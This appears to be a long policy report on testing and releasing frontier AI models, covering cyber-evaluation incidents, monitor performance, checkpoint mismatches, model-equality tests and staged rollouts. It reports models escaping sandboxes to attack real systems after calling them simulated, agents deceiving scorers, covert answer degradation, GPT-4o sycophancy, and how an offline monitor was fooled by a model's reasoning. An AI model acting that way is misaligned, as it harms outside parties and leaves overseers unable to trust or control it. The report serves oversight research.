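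Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that tasks are solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for some other way to succeed. OpenAI's agents did this on impossible ExploitGym tasks, and in some of Anthropic's runs the trouble began when a model could not reach its intended target. Checking every task takes time, but it also improves the benchmark's measurements, which broken tasks make less reliable.

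Each prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed and phrase the limits as instructions. If the network turns out to be open, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may give the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

The evidence that such instructions restrain models is mixed. When Anthropic added clues to the Opus 4.7 transcripts suggesting that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to restrain and stopped only when the evidence that its targets were real became unambiguous. Stating the scope explicitly is still worthwhile, if only because it gives a monitor definite limits to enforce.

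Live monitoring is the remedy that applies to all the incidents. Anthropic admits that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier for its own evaluations that detects attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must run a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and ends any run that violates it.

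Anthropic also replayed the three July incidents through two monitors it had built for other purposes. One is the "auto mode" classifier in its coding agent, which can block an action before it happens. The other is the offline monitor that reviews internal use afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed; about 1% of actions flagged |
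| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught; about 50% of actions flagged |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The offline monitor did badly on the most worrying incident because it read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But with the internal research model, it was the reasoning that revealed the harm. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases but cost more.

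The new escape classifier reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic built the classifier in response to those incidents. A kind of incident that its designers did not anticipate would be a harder test.

None of these measures would have closed the contractors' gap, which arose from how Anthropic managed an exemption. An independent commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends that logging keep running whenever someone disables blocking. For feedback work, a classifier could score each conversation without interrupting it, so raters would still see raw output while reviewers received the flags. The commentary also recommends that a separate service record each request and the settings in force before the request goes through. Comparing those records with the classifier's log would reveal any traffic that had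 bypassed the classifier.

A log can still stop receiving entries for other reasons, as happens with cloud services. The commentary therefore proposes regular test messages that a working classifier should catch. Engineers should treat the classifier as broken if it misses one. One such message sent through the contractors' platform in May 2025 would have exposed the gap, if it had carried the same flag as the contractors' traffic.

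Exemptions should also expire. Each one could name the model, people, platform and safeguard it affects, and blocking would resume after a fixed period unless someone renewed the exemption. With a 30-day limit, the contractors' exemption would have come up for renewal about ten times before April 2026. People can renew exemptions without thinking, but someone might have asked at least once why 50,000 contractors had a setting meant for internal use. A forgotten renewal would interrupt legitimate work, but that seems acceptable because contractors will complain about an interruption within hours, while nobody complains about a missing filter.

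### What fuller safeguards cost the test

Evaluators can object that every added safeguard makes a test less like the situation they want to measure. This is plainly correct for the classifiers on released models, and neither Anthropic's practices nor the commentary calls for them to block during cyber tests. Irregular similarly argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with a model.

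The objection is much weaker for isolation. A sealed sandbox removes only targets that were never part of the exercise. An unintended connection can spoil the result, because a model's attacks on an unrelated company don't measure how well it can solve the task. OpenAI's agents likewise spent much of their effort deceiving the scorer. Better containment would have made these tests more informative as well as safer.

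Live monitoring falls somewhere in between. Irregular notes that most classifiers flag the legitimate attacks that make up a cyber test, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. If a monitor had wrongly stopped 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would have ended about 1,400 harmless runs to catch six. Losing 1% of runs at random would hardly affect a capability estimate, but a monitor would probably stop the most inventive and persistent runs disproportionately, because they look the most suspicious, and those runs also show what the model can do. Evaluators could reduce this bias by pausing flagged runs for human review instead of discarding them, and by reporting stopped runs separately.

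Making the monitor more tolerant can lead it to allow actions it should block. Auto mode denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, and Anthropic suspects that this was partly because auto mode's instructions were not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. A monitor for cyber tests has to judge whether the target is within the agreed scope, since the same actions may be used on targets inside or outside it. This is easier if the evaluator has written down the permitted addresses and the monitor can see network traffic.

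For tests that still need the internet, Anthropic proposes to work out with each evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. If they can't, it is sensible to run the test offline and allow for the possibility that the result is too low when choosing the release safeguards. A simulated internet could recover some of the realism, but it makes tests of a model's behaviour harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that its surroundings were fake.

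The added safeguards also take computing power and time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new controls increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. Time may be the tighter constraint for outside evaluators. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, while Anthropic now wants its partners to test their sandboxes at length before starting evaluations. A developer that wants both the sandbox tests and the simulations will have to give evaluators the model earlier or release it later.

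## From the evaluated checkpoint to the model that is served

When testing ends, a company has results for one or more checkpoints and has to decide whether those results also apply to the system it is about to release. That system usually differs from what was tested. Engineers often keep training a model while evaluators test it, and other teams may finish the prompt, the classifiers and the routing only shortly before launch. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help to improve themselves, recommends evaluating an update in the configuration that users will get, including its memory, tool rules and workflows. This advice is sound but hard to follow completely, because a thorough evaluation can take weeks and someone may edit the system prompt as late as the morning of the launch.

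### How the tested and released systems come apart

Training after an evaluation changes the model's weights. A developer may fine-tune a model for a few more days to improve how it formats answers, and this can also affect how it handles dangerous requests. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows, by proof and by experiment, that tests of only a model's responses can't reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update. Most small updates may be harmless, but a developer with good results for an earlier checkpoint still needs at least some results for the later one.

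Extra training can weaken a safeguard too. Some safety classifiers read a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted embeddings by about one degree and found that a classifier's score fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance on the measure they used. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so an engineer monitoring confidence would have noticed little. The shift was artificial, and real updates may do less damage, but retesting a classifier on the final checkpoint takes little effort.

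A new system prompt changes behaviour without any training. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a one-line prompt stating that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally gave that name when asked. Asking a model for its name is therefore an unreliable way to identify it. Questions about size and precision were even less reliable, with success rates below 5%.

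Classifiers usually block answers, but they can also trigger other interventions. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that the system would quietly degrade its answers if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models, for example by modifying the prompt or adding a small set of fine-tuned weights. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this plausibly conflicted with Anthropic's own constitution for Claude, under which the model should be open about any way it is failing to help. After a public outcry, Anthropic began visibly routing such requests to another model, Opus 4.8. Forethought worries more broadly that a company could apply hidden changes like this to a small group of users, or even to one person. Test results for the checkpoint could then be accurate and still not describe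 what those people received.

Routing raises a similar problem for testers. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent evaluators could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered them. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so any "Fable 5" score would have at least partly measured the fallback model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. Smaller models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as how often users switch models, so there was no final version to test before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* raises the same problem for whole models, since a model that keeps learning while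 it serves users has no frozen checkpoint to evaluate.

### Compression

Storing a model's weights at lower precision makes it much cheaper to run but can also change its answers. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 35, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. The rounding slightly changes the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. The most likely word usually stays the same, but when two words are nearly tied their order can flip, and a different word early on can lead to a different answer. Such flips presumably matter most for requests that the model is only slightly more likely to refuse than to answer.

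Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* reports that compression looked harmless on the tests developers normally use to certify models. But a separate judge model found unprompted stereotypes in about 24% to 27% of a compressed model's answers to ordinary open questions, such as how to deal with tenants who are late with the rent. This held in all eight languages tested.

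The rate hardly depended on how strongly the model was compressed, so it is more informative to compare the compressed model's answers with the original model's answers to the same questions. Developers should compare free-text answers as well as multiple-choice ones, because a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks first, and small shifts in probability often don't change that. Developers can still use compression if they compress the model before the last round of safety tests and run those tests on the compressed version.

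### The o1 system card

OpenAI's release of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 is an early example of a mismatch that outsiders noticed. In the original system card, dated 5 December, OpenAI (2024) presented its results as applying to the whole o1 family. It warned that figures for the production model might vary slightly but did not name the checkpoints it had tested.

Readers soon saw that o1 had done worse than its preview version on some benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its Preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that this defeated the purpose of the system card, which was meant to establish whether the released model was safe. He had asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied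 to the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer.

OpenAI (2024) clarified in an amended card on 19 December that it had run its tests of refusals, jailbreaks, reasoning and performance in other languages on the version released on 5 December. External red-teaming and the Preparedness evaluations had used a "near-final" checkpoint. thezvi was therefore right about the dangerous-capability tests but wrong to infer that the refusal tests had also used an older version.

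OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later training had made only incremental improvements, such as better format and instruction following. But capability tests depend on these skills. When METR tested o1 as an agent, it estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the provided tools correctly. A version that follows instructions better would presumably avoid some of these. OpenAI described its Preparedness results as a lower bound on the risk, and testing a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further.

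This does not mean o1 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy models rated "medium" or below, and even thezvi would have been surprised if a retest had rated o1 "high". But a company can't know in advance whether the differences between two checkpoints will matter, and the case for skipping a retest gets weaker as a model approaches a threshold.

OpenAI replaced the model with an improved o1 on 17 December, before explaining which checkpoints it had tested. It noted in the amended card that the results did not cover the new version.

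### What later cards state about the tested snapshot

OpenAI was more explicit about o3-mini. The *o3-mini System Card* names a near-final and a launched checkpoint and reports that red-teaming and two persuasion studies used the near-final one. All other results come from the launched model. For GPT-5, however, the company went back to family names such as "gpt-5-thinking". Abraham and Bucknall point out that the API offers a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but that nothing in the GPT-5 system card links the published results to it.

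OpenAI also did not repeat its safety evaluations for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which runs the model with extra parallel computing. It judged the results for the ordinary setting to be "strong proxies". That judgment is plausible for refusals but would be less plausible for dangerous capabilities, because the extra computing is meant to make the model better at hard problems.

Practice in 2026 is uneven. The clearest statement that Abraham and Bucknall found is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic reports that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. The exceptions are some dangerous-capability results, which are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic published a single system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a reader applying a result to Fable 5 has to check whether Fable 5's additional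 classifiers were running during the test.

Reporting the highest score from several snapshots makes it harder to trace the result to the model that is served, but for a capability test it is more cautious than reporting the final snapshot's score alone. A refusal test is meant to show how the released system behaves, so it should use the final weights with the prompt and classifiers used in deployment. Both kinds of result belong in a system card, provided the developer states the snapshot, numerical precision and active safeguards for each.

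### Two audits of public documentation

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could connect published safety results to the model being served. They scored nine developers with their own APIs and seven hosting companies on 29 questions about topics such as versioning, changelogs and safety evaluations, with four more for the hosts. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, collecting more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then audited that evidence to see whether it justified the scores.

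Developers earned an average of 16.4 out of 37 possible points. Most published plenty of material, but almost none of it was linked to a specific served model.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can select and keep | 5 |
| A public list showing which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 |
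| The exact snapshot used in the safety evaluation | 1, partly |
| A way for outsiders to trace an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |

Anthropic was the developer that earned partial credit for naming the evaluated snapshot, but nobody outside the company can check that the weights, prompt and classifiers it serves match the ones in the evaluation. The model name in an API response is not independent evidence of a match, because the developer supplies it.

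*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reaches the same conclusion for 13 companies, seven developers and six hosts. It checks their public documentation for a versioned name for the evaluated model, an identifier, visible to API users, for the served version, and a clear account of when a change leads to re-evaluation or limits earlier safety claims. No company's documentation provided all three.

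The ICML audit also includes four small probes of live systems. They looked at:

- cases in which a model steers a risky request in a safer direction without refusing it
- differences between endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3
- differences between languages within a single deployment
- changes over 30 days under settings that should remove randomness

The probes showed that behaviour could vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date. They could not show why, because no public record tied the served system to a specific evaluated model. For example, *The Name Is Not the Model* reports that on one route to a model, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged system prompt. This never happened on another route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and the customer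 could not tell which.

Both audits measure public documentation, not internal controls. A company could keep private records that link every served model to its tests and still score zero on the last row of the table, so the results are not evidence that anyone served the wrong model. Good documentation doesn't prove that internal controls work either, since the one developer with partial credit is also the company whose contractors used models without bioweapon filters for eleven months. A second independent rater might have scored some borderline cases differently. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

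### Hashes, signatures and attestation

The simplest technical check is a *content hash*, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and with a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. The evaluation team computes the hash of the weights before testing and records it with the results. Before launch, the release team hashes the files it is about to serve. If the two hashes match, the files are the same.

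Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's audit, already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older versions available. This shows the method is practical for a commercial service, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files the hash identifies.

A hash of the weights leaves out the prompt, the classifiers and the routing. A company can cover these by hashing each component and storing the hashes with the test results. Hashes also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Converting the weights to another file format changes the hash even if the model behaves identically, and so does a deliberate reduction in precision. The release team can therefore conclude from a mismatch only that someone has to explain the change or retest the model.

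A *digital signature* adds evidence of who vouched for the bytes. The signer combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. However, a valid signature does not mean that anyone tested the file. A company may have signed an untested checkpoint or a version that it later withdrew, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. A signed statement from the evaluators listing the hash, the tests, the date and the results would be more useful for oversight. The release software could then reject any weights without such a statement.

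*Attestation* covers the step from the stored file to the running machine. Special hardware records hashes of the software that the machine loads and signs the record with a key built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can then compare the record with the expected values. Cai and colleagues consider such hardware a promising way to prove which model is running, but it requires particular infrastructure and adoption by providers. Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A router could still send a request to a different machine, and a classifier running elsewhere could have stopped working.

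A provider could instead produce a mathematical proof that it computed each answer correctly, but this has been far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus about 23 days for a preparatory stage. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit based on such proofs that is meant to add little overhead for honest providers and keep their models confidential.

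Signatures and attestation are only as reliable as the cryptography behind them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Because they did not name the algorithms, a company that signs its models cannot tell from public information whether its signing scheme is affected, unless it already uses the newer standards.

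Companies should keep signing models, since a signature under an older scheme is still better evidence than none, but they should make the signatures replaceable. A company should record which algorithm it used for each signature, add a second signature under a post-quantum standard, and do the same for older evaluation records that people still rely on. It is best to do this early, because once someone can forge signatures under a scheme, nobody can tell a genuine 2025 record from a forgery made in 2027 unless an outside party already holds a copy of the original. Attestation may take longer to fix, because a key built into a chip is harder to replace than one in software.

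### Comparing outputs

An outsider who cannot inspect the files or the machines can still compare the API's answers with those of a trusted reference copy of the model. The tester gives both the same prompts and checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Comparing individual answers is little help, because a model can answer the same question in many ways.

A common measure of the difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

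$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two independent answers from the reference model, and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the API. The kernel $k$ scores how similar two answers are, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many such pairs. The first term is the average similarity between two reference answers, and the second is the average similarity between two API answers. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference answer and an API answer. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is zero.

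Suppose the reference model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, while the API gives each answer half the time. Let $k$ be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.5. MMD² is then 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

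With a limited number of answers, the estimate will rarely be exactly zero, even for identical models. To account for this, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles and recalculate the measure, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the original, the tester concludes that the API is probably serving something else.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this method to language models. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected lower precision and hidden watermarks about three-quarters of the time (median power 77.4%). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected extra fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training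 data was computer code and the test used text from Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

An MMD of zero with this kernel does not prove that two models are the same. For example, one model might write "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability, while another writes "heads tails" or "tails heads" with equal probability. Every position is "heads" half the time for both models, so the MMD is zero, yet they never give the same answer. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing which tools an agent chooses from a short list instead of its text. With so few options, the test can use a kernel that gives zero only if the two sets of choices have identical probabilities.

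Results for compression are also inconsistent. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test's power to detect lower precision stayed below 20% for smaller models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) suggests that detection depends heavily on the prompt. If a provider sends a fraction ε of requests to a compressed copy, and each answer from that copy reveals it with probability *q*, an auditor needs about 3/(ε*q*) requests for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. For a very small model, a prompt that allowed varied answers gave *q* = 0.42, so an auditor would need about 72 requests for that chance of detecting a provider that diverted 10% of its traffic. A more predictable prompt gave *q* = 0.06, which was too close to the false-alarm rate to be useful.

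Later methods extract more information from each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each API answer against many answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

Karvonen and colleagues went further by removing most of the randomness. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and a number called a seed determines those random numbers. If the provider and the tester run the same model with the same seed, more than 98% of the tokens match, so a wrong model or precision is quickly noticeable. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It must allow for some mismatches because a busy server may add numbers in a different order, which changes how they are rounded. In one experiment, a model produced 80 different outputs when given the same prompt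 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness.

The hardest practical problem may be that honest providers also change a model's output, for instance by adding a default prompt or discouraging repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026) set the MMD test and the rank test to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that answered 10% of them with another model. *API-TAIL*'s own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, corrects for shifts that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that are still very unusual. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints.

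All three exceptions involved the previous release of the same model at the same size. In one of them, *API-TAIL* never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. This matters for oversight because a near-final checkpoint may be even closer to the released model than a previous release is. But a company that launches the wrong checkpoint by mistake will probably serve it to everyone, which is easier to detect than 10% substitution.

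A dishonest provider could also recognise likely test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The rank test has not been tried against someone who knows exactly how it works. Outsiders may also face contractual obstacles, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have terms that could be read as restricting it.

The tests that score answers under the advertised model also need a trusted copy of its weights, which outsiders don't have for models such as GPT or Claude. *KBF* (2026) avoids this requirement by using the API of a provider chosen in advance to fingerprint what a model does and does not know, then comparing other endpoints with that fingerprint. But a match shows only that an endpoint resembles what the chosen provider was serving when the fingerprint was taken. If that provider was already serving something other than the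 evaluated checkpoint, every later comparison will use the wrong reference.

A developer has its own weights, so it can use the stronger tests on itself. If it stored the seed with each answer, it could replay a random sample of production traffic through the evaluated checkpoint every day and investigate whenever the share of matching tokens fell. It would have to test the classifiers separately, because answers that a blocking classifier would let through are the same whether or not it is running.

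## Changes to a system already in use

A developer that launches exactly the checkpoint it evaluated will soon start to change the system. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, during the model's first year there. Between major updates, engineers edit prompts, adjust default settings and replace configuration files. These changes can take minutes and often get fewer checks than a new model would.

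### The path of an update

A careful update starts with a proposal that states what will change and why. A colleague reviews it, and engineers test the new version away from users. In a *staged rollout*, the company then gives the new version to a small share of users or machines and widens the release only if measurements stay acceptable. After full release, staff keep watching for problems that take longer to appear and keep the old version ready to restore.

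OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers try many small training adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate model. They test its skills and safety offline, while experienced staff talk to it in what the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users get the candidate, and OpenAI compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's.

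Amazon's cloud division, AWS, relies more on waiting. It typically pauses for at least an hour after updating one machine and at least 12 hours after updating the first region, according to Graphite. It can also require a minimum number of requests, such as 100, to make sure the new code has run.

Engineers often release changes to prompts, defaults and configuration without a staged rollout, and sometimes without review. They can make these changes without building new software, so the changes may go through a separate system with fewer checks. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) argues that prompt changes are releases too, and that most teams don't treat them that way. paddo has no survey to support "most", but several well-documented failures in 2025 and 2026 began with such changes.

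### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that the agent had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In use | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorten waits so long that the program seemed frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
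| Old reasoning removed from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Make it faster and cheaper to resume a session | A bug made the agent forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Make answers less wordy | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic knew from its tests that the lower effort setting gave slightly worse results in exchange for much shorter waits, and it explained the change in a message inside the product. But it misjudged what users wanted. Even after it added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change, most people kept the medium default, so in practice the company chose the setting for most users.

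The caching bug was harder to foresee. On a long task, the agent normally receives its earlier reasoning with every new request, so it can tell why it made its previous edits. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity, so someone returning after an hour would have to pay to process the whole history again. To shorten that history, Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once, but the bug caused the software to remove it again on every later turn. The agent kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier edits. Any monitor that relied on the same shortened history would also have lost that reasoning, although Anthropic does not report that this happened.

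Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff all failed to reveal the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and tests that run without pausing don't create such sessions. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One affected message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

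The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, usually, at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran broader evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

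The causes were hard to identify because their schedules overlapped. On 1 April, the lower effort setting alone affected someone who started a new session, while someone who resumed a session after a long lunch also had the caching bug. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, but the bug continued for three more days, so complaints could persist after engineers had fixed one of the causes. Together, the problems looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which the company could not at first distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It had a similar problem in 2025, when three bugs in its serving infrastructure overlapped.

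Logs of the agent's behaviour might have exposed the problem sooner. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted towards editing without researching first, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to make prompt changes easier to audit. It will also roll out changes that could reduce intelligence gradually and monitor them for longer. These measures are sensible, but the last one requires someone to recognise the risk in advance. The engineers who wrote the caching change thought of it as an efficiency improvement and might not have identified it as a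 risk to intelligence. It would be safer to roll out every change gradually unless someone gives a reason not to.

### How many trials a staged rollout needs

A gradual rollout might still have missed the effect of the length limit, because a 3% drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Anthropic does not specify whether the drop was relative or in percentage points, or what the original score was. The share of tasks the agent completes successfully could, for example, have fallen from 80% to 77%.

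Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates of the old and new versions, $q_1$ and $q_2$ the corresponding failure rates, and $\Delta$ the difference $p_1 - p_2$. If each version attempts $n$ independent tasks, the observed difference has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1q_1 + p_2q_2}{n}}$$

At a two-sided significance level of 5%, the tester reports a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The tester also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting $\Delta = 2.80 \times SE$, squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives

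$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(p_1q_1 + p_2q_2)}{\Delta^2}$$

In this example, $n$ ≈ 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks for each version. If the 3% were a relative fall, from 80% to 77.6%, the tester would need about 4,500. Detecting a fall from 80% to 40% would take only about 20. With 100 tasks per version, the tester could reliably detect a drop of about 18 points, which is enough to catch broken code but not a slightly worse prompt.

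The formula assumes groups of equal size. When only a small share of users gets the new version, everyone else forms a much larger comparison group, so the new version needs fewer trials. For a service that handles 10,000 similar tasks a day, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| Share of tasks on the new version | Tasks needed on the new version | Time needed | Extra failures in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
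| 1% | 1,560 | 16 days | 47 |
| 5% | 1,620 | 3 days | 48 |
| 50% | 2,940 | 14 hours | 88 |

A 1% stage does less harm per day than a 5% stage but takes five times as long to reveal this fault, so the total number of extra failures is about the same. The small stage helps much more with severe faults, which staff notice quickly. If a change made every task fail and staff took an hour to react, a 1% stage would lose about four tasks and a full release more than 400. This favours starting with a very small stage to catch crashes, then widening it fairly soon to look for subtler problems.

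Looking separately at the sessions a change affects also helps. Suppose that 5% of sessions sit idle for over an hour and the caching bug cuts their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by only one percentage point, which would take about 25,600 sessions per version to detect. An engineer who looked only at idle sessions would need about 80 per version, which is roughly how many there would be in 1,600 sessions of all kinds.

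Real rollouts usually need more data than the formula suggests, because one person's tasks tend to be similar and so are not independent. A team that tracks 20 independent measures at the 5% level also has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and checking the results every day raises that chance further. paddo reports that the payments company Stripe automatically reversed 1,100 of 5,978 releases in a year, but Stripe did not disclose how many of those were false alarms. Offline tests can detect small drops with less data, because both versions attempt the same tasks and differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

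### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A larger trial would not have helped, because users liked this behaviour. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

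Offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company gave the positive test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and launched the model.

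OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less favourable account, based on interviews with current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The same version had won the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. If this is right, the testers had identified the fault but had no power to stop the launch.

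By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier model, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the earlier model was sycophantic too, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure was considerable.

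OpenAI has promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates with volunteers first, and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. Testers with a veto will sometimes delay a harmless update because of a hunch. That delay is acceptable for a change in personality, because users can easily wait another week for it.

### Changes to Grok that bypassed review

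OpenAI's testers saw the update before the public did, but at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changes to the chatbot Grok reached the public in 2025 after review had failed or someone had bypassed it.

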